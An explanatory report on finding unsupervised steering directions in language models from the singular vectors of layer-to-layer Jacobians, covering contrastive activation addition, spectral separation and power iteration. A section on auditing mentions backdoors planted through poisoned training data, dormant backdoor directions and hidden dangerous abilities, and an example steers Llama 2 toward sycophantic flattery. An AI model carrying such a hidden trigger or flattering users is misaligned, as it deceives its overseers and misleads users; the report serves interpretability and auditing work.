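# Singular vectors of layer-to-layer Jacobians as unsupervised steering directions

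## Steering vectors, the residual stream and the Jacobian between two layers

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change what it writes. They usually build these vectors from labelled examples of a behaviour they already have in mind, such as flattery or refusal. Some newer methods need no labels. Researchers look for directions in which a small push at an early layer causes an unusually large change at a later layer, and only then check what the model does under that push. The simplest of these methods starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's, and uses its leading singular vectors as steering vectors.

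### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer it converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Every layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that both parts work on one running vector per token position. Each part takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in. They call the running vector the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, layer k turns the stream hₖ₋₁ into

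hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ),

where h′ₖ is the stream once attention has added its share. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which rescales the stream before each part takes its input.) The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

Steering depends on this additive structure. A vector added at layer 8 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads do remove old contents this way. They also observed that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and a researcher looking for something in it has to search among directions. There are many to search, since the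 stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The two parts of a layer do different work. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head takes something from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. A push at one word can for this reason show up at later words. The MLP works on each position separately. In its standard form it computes

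MLP(h) = W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ maps the stream to a larger set of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The activation function g then acts on each unit separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the stream.

Without g, the MLP would be a linear map plus a constant, and doubling a push would exactly double its effect. The original transformer used ReLU for g, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a hidden unit receives −1 on some prompt, so its output is zero. A push that raises the input by 0.3 leaves the output at zero. A push four times as long raises both the input and the output to 0.2, and a longer push in the same direction raises the output further. Testing only tiny pushes would therefore suggest that the direction has no effect on this unit. Newer models often use smoother, gated versions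 of the MLP, such as the SwiGLU block in Llama 3, but these are still nonlinear. Attention is nonlinear too, because the attention weights depend on the stream.

A map that crosses ten or twenty such layers has no simple formula, in large part because of the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had much less success with them than with attention. The methods in the following sections avoid this problem by treating the layers between two points as a single function, which one can run, differentiate or approximate without understanding each step inside it.

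### Steering vectors from labelled pairs

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason for expecting that adding a constant vector to the residual stream will produce more than noise. It holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space, so moving the activations along that direction should strengthen the concept and moving them the other way should weaken it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are encoded this way, from a weak version, in which only some are. They cite the success of steering, among other evidence, in support of the weak version, and list considerable evidence against the strong one.

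The most common recipe for a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They began with a behaviour and a set of multiple-choice questions about it. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from humans, one question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and offers consent as answer A and refusal as answer B. Each question yields two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end, one letter matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. The researchers ran both prompts, recorded the stream at the answer letter in some layer L, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset D:

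v = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)].

Here a_L is the activation at layer L, p is the question, and c₊ and c₋ are the two answers. Everything the two prompts share should cancel, and averaging over hundreds of pairs should remove the quirks of individual questions, leaving a direction for the behaviour. To steer, they multiplied v by a chosen number and added it at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier increases the behaviour and a negative one reduces it. When they asked Llama 2 whether people should eat only dessert, the model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted.

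CAA takes little compute because it needs only forward passes through the model. It shifted answers in the intended direction for most of the seven behaviours its developers tried, but large multipliers damaged the quality of the text, so a steering vector's length matters as well as its direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering vectors as effective on average, but with effects that vary between samples and are unreliable for many behaviours.

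The more important limit of CAA here is that someone has to think of a behavior, such as sycophancy, before they can write the questions that produce a vector for it.

### Behaviours that nobody has named

This limit matters most to people who audit models. If an attacker has planted a behaviour by tampering with the training data, the auditor does not know what to look for. Even without an attacker, models respond so differently to different phrasings that an evaluator who fails to get a dangerous ability out of a model cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompts were wrong. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) raises both concerns and states the unsupervised version of the steering problem, which is to take a model and a handful of prompts and find changes to the model's internals that bring out systematically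 different behaviours, without specifying those behaviours beforehand.

Mack and Turner set three goals for a solution. First, a change to the model's internals should generalise, with a recognisable effect across many prompts, so that an auditor can learn what it does by trying it out. Second, the changes together should cover a wide range of behaviours, including ones that begin with words the model would almost never produce by itself. Third, they should help detect anomalies. An auditor could collect many vectors before a model is deployed and later raise an alarm if its activations resemble one of them. Mack and Turner offered these goals as hopes for the approach and left the third for later work. They called the problem "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", or MELBO. Later writers have used the acronym for Mack and Turner's search method, which looks for vectors of a fixed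 length that change a later layer's activations as much as possible. This report uses MELBO in that narrower sense from here on.

The best known of the earlier unsupervised tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Training it takes a great deal of text. Mack and Turner also argue that this training does not reward it for keeping a direction that never becomes active in that text, and the direction behind a dormant backdoor may well be of this kind. They instead select directions by their effect on later activations, and one prompt may be enough to find such a direction. If a vector changes later activations far more than expected for its length, they reason, then later layers must be using that direction for something, whether or not ordinary text ever activates it.

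### The downstream change and its derivative

To make "effect" precise, fix a prompt, a source layer s, a later target layer t, and a set of token positions. Run the model once as normal and record the stream at layer t. Then run it again on the same prompt, adding the same vector θ to the stream at layer s at every chosen position, and let the remaining layers compute from there. The downstream change at position i is

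Δᵢ(θ) = hₜ(i; θ) − hₜ(i; 0),

the steered stream minus the unsteered one. Each position gives one such vector. Researchers either average them or stack them into a single long vector, and Δ(θ) stands for the result. With no push there is no change, so Δ(0) = 0. At a position that received the push, the additive structure of the stream means that the change consists of θ itself, carried along in the sum, plus whatever differences θ has caused in the outputs of layers s+1 to t.

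The layer-to-layer Jacobian J is the derivative of Δ at θ = 0. The entry in row a and column b gives the rate at which coordinate a of the target changes as one increases coordinate b of θ. For a very short vector,

Δ(θ) ≈ Jθ,

with an error that shrinks roughly as the square of the length of θ. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and one averages over positions, J is a square matrix with almost 17 million entries.

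The chain rule shows what J contains. Take the simplest case of a single token, and let Mₖ be the derivative of everything layer k adds with respect to the stream it receives. Then

J = (I + Mₜ) ⋯ (I + Mₛ₊₂)(I + Mₛ₊₁),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this out gives I, which is the push arriving unaltered, then the single matrices Mₖ, which are its effects through one layer each, and then products of two or more, which are its effects through chains of layers. With many tokens the same product holds for larger matrices that also link positions. In a ReLU model, the MLP's contribution to each Mₖ keeps the hidden units that are on for this prompt and drops those that are off. So J belongs to a particular prompt, and it holds every one of these switches where the prompt has left it. The unit in the earlier example, sitting at −1, contributes nothing to J, although a long enough push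 would turn it on.

A matrix this large is hard to inspect entry by entry. The singular value decomposition rewrites it as

J = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are unit directions in the source layer at right angles to one another. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, which are unit directions in the target layer, again mutually at right angles. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The three matrices fit together in the rule

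Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ.

A very small push along vᵢ moves the target layer along uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. If σ₁ were 20, a push of length 0.01 along v₁ would move the target by about 0.2. The response to any other small push is the sum of the responses to its components along the vᵢ. J maps a small sphere of pushes around zero to an ellipsoid of responses, and pushes along the vᵢ with the largest σᵢ land on its longest axes.

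### Why push early and read late

These definitions leave the choice of s and t open. Mack and Turner chose an early source and a late target because of a hypothesis about how transformers produce text. On this view, the early layers compute meaningful summaries of the input, the middle layers turn those summaries into something like a plan for the response, and the last layers turn the plan into particular words. Changing the summaries could then switch the model from one plan to another. For example, if an early layer encodes that a request is harmful and later layers turn this into a refusal, changing the early direction should change whether the model refuses. Measuring the effect before the final layers would favour vectors that change the plan over vectors that change only the next word.

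The evidence for this conjecture about what different layers do is indirect. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 2 on their paired prompts and found that the two sides of a behaviour separated about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation appeared quite suddenly between layers 9 and 10 of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. This is consistent with high-level information about a response being available fairly early, but it does not establish that later layers use the information in the way the hypothesis requires.

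A large effect does not by itself establish that a direction has a meaning. Mack and Turner had the impression that random vectors of the same length as their more interesting ones mostly left the model's answer unchanged or reworded it. This gives some support for a connection between effect and meaning, because large responses would then be rare enough to call for an explanation. But a push can also put the stream into a state that no text would produce, and the model may then write gibberish, which is also a large change. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences its expression. They add that even a direction that reliably turns refusal on or off need not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. The singular values of J measure causal influence on a layer's activations,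 and their calculation does not involve concepts.

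## What the singular vectors of the Jacobian pick out

When the steering vector θ is very small, the downstream change is close to Jθ. The most effective direction is therefore the unit vector v that makes Jv longest. This is v₁, the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value.

### The directions of greatest effect

The proof takes a few lines. The right singular vectors are at right angles to one another and together span the whole source layer, so any unit vector v is a sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, in which the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. J sends each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, and the uᵢ are also at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

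‖Jv‖² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + c₃²σ₃² + …

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, σ₁². ‖Jv‖ is therefore at most σ₁, and it reaches that maximum when v = v₁. If v must be orthogonal to v₁, then c₁ is zero, the largest remaining value is σ₂², and v₂ maximizes ‖Jv‖. Each later singular vector likewise maximizes ‖Jv‖ among unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

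The same formula gives the response to a random push. In a stream with d dimensions, each cᵢ² averages 1/d over random unit vectors, so the average squared response is the mean of the σᵢ². Suppose d is 4,096, σ₁ is 20 and every other singular value is 1. A random push of length 0.01 then moves the target layer by about 0.0105, while a push of the same length along v₁ moves it by 0.2. Trying random directions would almost never turn up v₁, because in so many dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to any particular direction.

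A small push along vᵢ moves the target layer along uᵢ, so small pushes along two different right singular vectors move it in orthogonal directions. The two pushes may still produce the same behaviour, since later layers can turn both changes into the same words. The results do not depend on the stream's coordinates, because rotating the stream and its matrices leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates the singular vectors with everything else.

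### The Jacobian of an MLP layer

To see where large singular values could come from, it helps to work out J for a single MLP layer, setting attention and normalisation aside. Write the MLP's matrices W₁ and W₂ as W_in and W_out and its activation function g as φ, and leave out the constant terms. The layer then turns the stream x into

x + W_out φ(W_in x).

Consider one hidden unit, or neuron. It has a reading direction w, which is a row of W_in, and a writing direction o, which is a column of W_out. Its input is the dot product w·x, and it adds φ(w·x) times o to the stream. A small push δ changes its input by w·δ. Its output changes by φ′(w·x) times that amount, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and the stream moves by the result along o. Adding up all the neurons, plus the push itself, gives

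J = I + W_out diag(φ′(W_in x)) W_in.

The middle matrix has the neurons' slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With ReLU, each slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the MLP block's Jacobian then differs between prompts only in which neurons contribute to it. Smoother activation functions can also have slopes between 0 and 1 or slightly outside that range. In a SwiGLU block, each hidden unit multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so the derivative has a second term, and both terms depend on the prompt.

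For a stack of such layers, the chain-rule product becomes

J = (I + W_out,t D_t W_in,t) ⋯ (I + W_out,s+1 D_s+1 W_in,s+1),

where D_k holds the gates of layer k as they stand in the unsteered run. Multiplying out two layers shows how neurons combine. If an earlier neuron reads along w and writes along o, and a later one reads along w′ and writes along o′, the pair contributes a term that reads along w, writes along o′, and has strength w′·o. The term is present only if both neurons are on for this prompt, and it is large only if the later neuron reads roughly what the earlier one writes.

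*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU network as a collection of linear maps that share the same weights. The input determines the pattern of gates, which determines the map that applies. As long as no gate changes, the Jacobian gives the exact effect of a push of any length. Once a push flips a gate, a different linear map applies, and the original Jacobian no longer describes it.

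### One neuron in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has a stream with two coordinates and one ReLU neuron. The neuron reads coordinate 2 and writes twice its value to coordinate 1. If it is on, a push (a, b) arrives as (a + 2b, b), so

J = [[1, 2], [0, 1]].

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. This matrix is [[1, 2], [2, 5]] and its eigenvalues are about 5.83 and 0.17, so the singular values are 2.41 and 0.41. The top right singular vector is (0.38, 0.92) and the top left one is (0.92, 0.38). A small push along the top right singular vector, which is mostly along coordinate 2, comes out 2.41 times as long and mostly along coordinate 1. The second right singular vector is (0.92, −0.38). A small push along it shrinks to 0.41 of its length, because the neuron subtracts most of what the push added to coordinate 1.

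Even with a single neuron, the top singular vector is a compromise between the direction the neuron reads, (0, 1), and whatever the residual stream carries forward unaltered. A push along (0, 1) arrives as (2, 1), with a length of 2.24. Tilting the push towards coordinate 1 weakens the neuron's response a little but adds to the stream directly in the direction where the neuron writes, and the length rises to 2.41. The top vector gets closer to (0, 1) as the neuron gets stronger. If the neuron wrote ten times its input instead of twice, the top vector would be within 6 degrees of (0, 1).

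On a prompt where the neuron is off, its term is zero, J is the identity matrix, and every push keeps its original length. Both singular values are 1, so no direction is better than any other. Software will still return two singular vectors, but they depend on the algorithm and contain no information about the network.

### Why a few singular values dominate

Depth tends to make J stretch some directions much more than others, even though the contributions of the thousands of neurons in each layer of a real model could in principle average out. Haas and colleagues explain why by studying products of random weight matrices with random gates in between, the form that the Jacobian of a plain ReLU network takes before training. They proved that, as the number of layers L increases, the i-th singular value behaves roughly like exp(γᵢL), with a different growth rate γᵢ for each of the leading ones.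 Small differences in growth rates compound. If one direction grows by 20 per cent per layer and another by 10 per cent, the first is nearly six times as long as the second after 20 layers. In the limit, each leading singular value becomes negligible compared with the one before it, which Haas and colleagues call spectral separation.

Separation also affects the singular vectors. If a product of many layers, A, has well-separated singular values, and B is the product of the layers before it, then the top left singular vectors of AB are close to those of A. This is because A maps a sphere to a very elongated ellipsoid, and moderate distortions before A hardly change the directions of the long axes. Haas and colleagues checked this on random networks 128 units wide by comparing the left singular vectors of the second half of the layers with those of the full stack. Their match score rose from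 0.26 with two layers to 0.84 with twenty. Transposing the matrices gives the same result for the right singular vectors, which are the ones that matter for steering. Once the product of the layers nearest the source has well-separated singular values, those layers largely fix the top right singular vectors, so moving the target layer later should change them little.

In slides for the same work, Haas and colleagues describe a feedback loop during training: separation aligns the singular vectors, and alignment then increases the separation. They prove the first half, and the second half under stronger assumptions. They suggest that the loop occurs in any network built as a product of factors, whatever its training data. However, their experiments used networks with gates fixed in advance and no skip connections (the paths that carry the residual stream past each layer), trained on small tasks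 such as recognising handwritten digits. In a transformer, skip connections add the identity matrix to every factor, which by itself pulls all the singular values towards 1.

Direct measurements on transformers do show a strong concentration, and most of it comes from training. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and multiplied them together from the first layer to the last. They summarised each product by its effective rank,

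exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ².

The effective rank is exactly k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B, and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. They could also measure a copy of OLMo with its initial random weights, which had an effective rank of about 326. That figure may be too low, because they kept only the 512 leading directions while multiplying, which capped the effective rank at 512. Training may therefore have reduced it by more than the eightfold drop they measured.

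Fernando and Guitchounts overstate their result when they conclude that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end. Effective rank measures how the squared stretch is distributed across directions, and a direction with a small share may still get through. Their experiment also differs from steering in two ways. They computed each Jacobian for a single token attending only to itself, which removes any effect that attention carries from one token to another. They also started the product at the first layer, and effective rank fell most steeply in the early layers, so the stretch of a J that starts at layer 8 is probably less concentrated in a few directions.

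Their explanation for the collapse fits the two-dimensional example. The matrix [[1, 2], [0, 1]] has the same eigenvalues as the identity, both equal to 1, but it stretches one direction to 2.41 times its length and shrinks another to 0.41. The difference comes entirely from the entry 2, through which the neuron reads from one direction and writes to another. Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition to separate each layer's Jacobian into its eigenvalues and an off-diagonal remainder of this kind. Deleting the remainder raised the effective rank for Llama from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. The uneven stretching in trained transformers thus seems to depend heavily on moving content from some directions to others, and much less on simply amplifying a direction in place.

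### Whether layers share their singular directions

Concentration would be easy to explain if successive layers all stretched the same directions. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for this in more than 30 trained language models in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. They left the skip connection out of each layer's Jacobian, because the identity matrix it adds could make layers look alike. Then they tested whether the top singular vectors of one layer's Jacobian also diagonalize another's. If Jₗ is the Jacobian of layer l, and U′ and V′ hold the top left and right singular vectors of the Jacobian of layer l′, then U′ᵀJₗV′ should be close to diagonal when the two layers share their directions.

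Aubry and colleagues found that the singular vectors of different layers' Jacobians agreed in trained models but not in untrained ones. This agreement, which they call coupling, grew during training in the two models with intermediate checkpoints, and became strongest between neighbouring layers. It also held between the Jacobians at different tokens in a prompt. Models with stronger coupling tended to score higher on benchmarks. The agreement across layers and tokens is encouraging for steering, because a direction that mattered only at one word in one layer would be a poor candidate for a vector added at every position.

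Aubry and colleagues also work out what would happen under perfect coupling, where all layers have the same singular vectors and each layer's left vectors match its right vectors. A component along the j-th shared direction would grow by a factor of 1 + sⱼ in each layer, where sⱼ is the singular value without the skip connection. Over L layers, the total growth would be (1 + sⱼ)ᴸ, and small differences between the sⱼ would again compound, leaving a few directions dominant.

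The second condition looks doubtful. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the top 64 left singular vectors of each layer with the top 64 right singular vectors of the next and found about as much overlap as between random sets of directions. Within single layers of Llama, with the skip connection removed, the overlap between left and right vectors stayed below about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is compatible with the coupling result, because Aubry and colleagues compared two layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other. Both pairs can match even if the first layer's output directions don't match the second layer's input directions. But the low overlap makes repeated stretching along one shared direction unlikely to be the main reason for the concentration, at least in the models Fernando and Guitchounts measured.

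A third study, which does not use singular vectors, also supports the idea that responses to small pushes are simple. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) approximated the layers of GPT-2-large by linear maps on only 32 dimensions and used this reduced model to predict how much a small push at each layer would change the final output. Its ranking of the layers matched the real one almost perfectly on tasks such as sentiment and toxicity. The average rank correlation was 0.995 for the largest GPT-2 they tried, but only about 0.77 for the smallest. Because they built the 32 dimensions around directions taken from labelled examples, the result shows that a few dimensions can capture the response to a known concept direction, but not that one can find the concept by looking for large responses.

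### Precedents in image generators

The hope that large responses would lead to concepts came from work on images. In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. They computed the Jacobian of the picture with respect to the latent vector and, without any attribute labels, moved the latent vector along the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors. For a generator trained on photographs of bedrooms, the first direction changed the camera angle but kept the contents of the room. For faces, leading directions changed attributes such as hair length, head orientation and background colour, usually one or two at a time.

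The Jacobian changes from one latent vector to the next, a complication that also applies to language models. Ramesh and colleagues therefore recomputed the singular vector at every small step and followed a curved path. Singular vectors of the same rank also altered different attributes in different faces. The first changed the angle of the head in one starting face, the gender in a second and the hair length in a third. To get directions with consistent meanings, they had to train the generator with a penalty that aligned its leading singular vectors with fixed coordinates. In the version that gave the most usable factors, they aligned 32 vectors and described 19 of the coordinates. Several descriptions overlapped, and three coordinates had the label "hair color and hair style". The image work therefore supports a few dozen meaningful directions at most, and the clearest ones come from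 a model trained to have them. Ramesh and colleagues suggested extending their approach to models that generate text.

Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, offered a closer parallel to layer-to-layer steering. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the Jacobian from the noisy picture to the features inside the denoising network, so its outputs are internal activations, as they are for J. Because the Jacobian depends on the input, the paper averages the directions found for individual pictures into global ones.

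Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, used the leading right singular vector for a different purpose, to stop diffusion models from reproducing training pictures. As the noise is removed, the largest singular value of the denoiser's Jacobian rises well above the rest and later falls back towards them. The rise is sharper when the model is about to copy a training picture, and after it small disturbances have much less effect on the outcome. Jaziri and colleagues therefore split each denoising step into a part along the leading direction and a part at right angles to it, and altered only the first. They report that this steers generation away from memorised pictures, including in large text-to-image models. The leading direction was useful here even though it did not stand for any nameable attribute of the picture.

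### Weaker results in language models

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) looked for interpretable features in language models using the Jacobians between adjacent layers, and had less success than the work on GANs would suggest. One possible reason is that each Jacobian spanned only one layer. The identity matrix makes up a large part of a single layer's Jacobian, and one layer does not separate the singular values as much as many layers do. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts measured an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone, compared with 6.7 for the whole stack.

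But Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the Jacobian from each layer to the last. The results changed little, and their features were still not interpretable. Another possible explanation is that singular vectors have to be orthogonal and so cannot match the directions a model uses to represent its concepts, which may not be. Methods that use higher derivatives aim to remove this restriction. The method may also suit steering better than their task, because a full set of interpretable features is much harder to get from singular vectors than one or two directions that change a model's behaviour.

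### Signs, ties and small changes

One limit, however good the model or the prompt, is that J does not determine the sign of a steering direction. If v and u are a pair of singular vectors, so are −v and −u, with the same singular value, and a computation may return either pair. Very short pushes along v and −v have exactly opposite effects, but longer ones may not. For example, if a ReLU neuron is barely on, a push one way raises its output steadily, while a push the other way turns it off and then has no further effect. A researcher therefore has to try both signs.

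Ties between singular values are a more serious problem. When the neuron in the two-dimensional example was off, all directions were tied and the singular vectors had no meaning. The same happens on a smaller scale when only two singular values are equal. If σ₃ = σ₄, J determines the plane that contains v₃ and v₄, but any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid singular vectors. An interpretation of v₃ alone would then describe a direction that the computation picked arbitrarily. Haas and colleagues note a similar limit to their alignment result. Where several singular values are close together, they expect only the space spanned by the corresponding vectors to settle, and the individual vectors may still rotate within it.

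Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble, because tiny changes to J can then rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. For example, the matrix with 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has (1, 0) as its top right singular vector. Replacing both zeros with 0.1 rotates that vector by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 5, the same change rotates it by only about 1 degree.

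Wedin's theorem, from 1972, gives the general rule. Let E be the difference between two versions of J, for example from two wordings of a prompt, and let ‖E‖ be its largest singular value. A simple form of the theorem bounds the angle θ between the two top right singular vectors, after matching their signs:

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂).

The top vector is stable if the gap below σ₁ is much larger than the change. The stability of each later vector depends on the gap to the nearest other singular value, and these gaps are often small. The bound does not assume that the change is random, so it holds even for a change chosen to do as much damage as possible. It does not guarantee stability under large changes, and flipping a gate can cause one. In the two-dimensional example, the gap between the singular values is 2, and turning the neuron off changes J by a matrix whose largest singular value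 is also 2. The upper bound on the sine is then 2, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

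## Computing the directions without building the matrix

A researcher could find the singular vectors by computing each entry of J and passing the matrix to a standard linear algebra routine. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers is easy to store, at about 67 megabytes, but calculating its entries takes a lot of compute.

### The cost of J

Deep-learning software computes derivatives by running the model forwards, storing the intermediate values, and then working back from a single output number to find how that number depends on everything before it. The last step is called a backward pass. If the number is u·Δ(θ), for a chosen vector u in the target layer, the backward pass at θ = 0 returns Jᵀu, called a vector-Jacobian product. Setting u to 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the others gives one row of J. With the target averaged over token positions, computing all of J therefore takes one backward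 pass per target dimension, or 4,096 passes for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

Fernando and Guitchounts could compute exact matrices of this size because they ran each calculation through an isolated copy of one layer, on a single token. A J that spans twenty layers and a whole prompt takes far more computation per row.

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a steering method that uses the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last one. They built this matrix exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, but found this infeasible for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose streams have 4,096. Their GPT-2 runs took about three GPU-minutes per case. The Llama runs, which avoided building the matrix, took about a minute and a half, although Llama is more than sixty times larger. Part of this difference in time arose because they recomputed the Jacobian at each of 30 steering steps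 on GPT-2 but computed it only once per case on the larger models.

### Power iteration

Power iteration finds v₁ using only products with J and Jᵀ. J sends vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, and Jᵀ sends uᵢ back to σᵢvᵢ, so

JᵀJvᵢ = σᵢ²vᵢ.

Multiplying any vector by JᵀJ scales its component along each vᵢ by σᵢ². Since σ₁ is the largest singular value, the component along v₁ dominates after enough multiplications. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) used this method, called power iteration, on image generators, where the full Jacobian was also intractable. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, applied it to language models and named their method Power Steering after it.

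Ayyub's code starts from a random unit vector v and repeats five steps:

1. Run the model forwards with θ = 0 added at the source layer, and record the activations at the target layer.
2. Take a placeholder vector u in the target layer and run a backward pass to get Jᵀu, keeping a record of the calculation so that the software can differentiate it again.
3. Differentiate the number (Jᵀu)·v with respect to u, which gives Jv.
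4. Run a backward pass with Jv in place of u, which gives JᵀJv.
5. Divide the result by its length and use it as the new v.

The third step works because (Jᵀu)·v equals u·(Jv). This is linear in u, so its derivative with respect to u is Jv for any u, and Ayyub sets u to zero. The computation is indirect because an ordinary backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ, not J.

Forward-mode differentiation would give Jv in a single forward pass, but Wang and colleagues report that it conflicts with the optimised attention and normalisation code used at this scale. They instead approximate Jv by running the remaining layers twice, once with a small multiple of v added to the input and once with it subtracted, and dividing the difference between the outputs by the distance between the two inputs. Jaziri and colleagues do the same in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

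This can converge quickly. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, JᵀJ was [[1, 2], [2, 5]] and the top right singular vector was (0.38, 0.92). Starting from (1, 0), the first iteration gives (0.45, 0.89) and the second gives (0.38, 0.92).

Because the algorithm never builds J, a researcher can change what J measures by changing the forward pass. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) multiplies an image model's output by a mask, so that the singular vectors give the directions that most change one region of the picture. In a language model, restricting the target to certain token positions would similarly give the directions that most change the target at those positions.

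### How fast it converges

After n iterations, the component along v₂ has shrunk relative to the component along v₁ by a factor of

(σ₂/σ₁)²ⁿ.

If the two largest singular values are 10 and 7, each iteration multiplies this error by 0.49, and five iterations reduce it to about 3 per cent of its initial size. If they are 10 and 9.5, about 60 per cent of the error remains after five iterations, and reducing it to 3 per cent takes about 35 iterations.

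The other components matter too, because there are so many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along v₁, so the rest of the vector starts out about 64 times as large as that component. If σ₁ is 10 and every other singular value is 5, the rest is about 6 per cent as large as the v₁ component after five iterations.

Power iteration is fast when the singular values fall steeply. *JIVE* (2026), which uses Jacobians to get more varied pictures from image generators, reports a steep fall in two models. It also reports that random pushes generally did not change the final image meaningfully.

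Slow convergence does little harm if the aim is only to find a sensitive direction. For example, if σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 9.5, J stretches any unit vector in the span of v₁ and v₂ by between 9.5 and 10. Slow convergence matters more if someone wants to interpret the vector, because a second run from a different random start could return a noticeably different mixture of v₁ and v₂.

### Finding several vectors at once

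To find more than one direction, Ayyub used block power iteration. He started with several random orthogonal vectors and repeatedly multiplied each by JᵀJ. Multiplication alone would turn them all towards v₁, so after each round he applied the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the earlier ones and rescales it to length 1.

The block as a whole settles on the space spanned by the leading singular vectors sooner than its members settle on individual ones. The Rayleigh-Ritz step separates them at the end. Let the columns of Q be the vectors in the block. For a block of 12, the matrix

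B = QᵀJᵀJQ

is only 12 by 12, and a computer can find its eigenvectors almost instantly. If w is one of them, Qw is an estimate of a right singular vector of J, and the eigenvalue is an estimate of the squared singular value.

Iterating on a block of p vectors with a Rayleigh-Ritz step largely solves the problem of two close singular values at the top. Each iteration multiplies the error in the i-th vector by about (σₚ₊₁/σᵢ)², so the speed of convergence depends on the gap between σᵢ and the first singular value *outside* the block. If σ₁ is 10, σ₂ is 9.5 and σ₁₃ is 3, a block of 12 finds both v₁ and v₂ accurately within five iterations.

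The last vectors in the block converge most slowly. If σ₁₂ is 3.1, the error in the twelfth vector is still about 72 per cent of its initial size after five iterations. To reduce this error, Ayyub added extra "padding" vectors to the block and discarded them at the end. With eight of them and a σ₂₁ of 2.5, the error after five iterations would be about 12 per cent of its initial size.

Real spectra seem to have this shape. Ayyub reports that block iteration converged in under five iterations for every model and layer pair he tried. He also reports that the singular values were nearly equal beyond roughly the top five, which made the later vectors noisy without enough padding. He lacked the budget to repeat many of the experiments with more padding. Both findings can hold if the leading vectors converged while the later ones were still mixed together.

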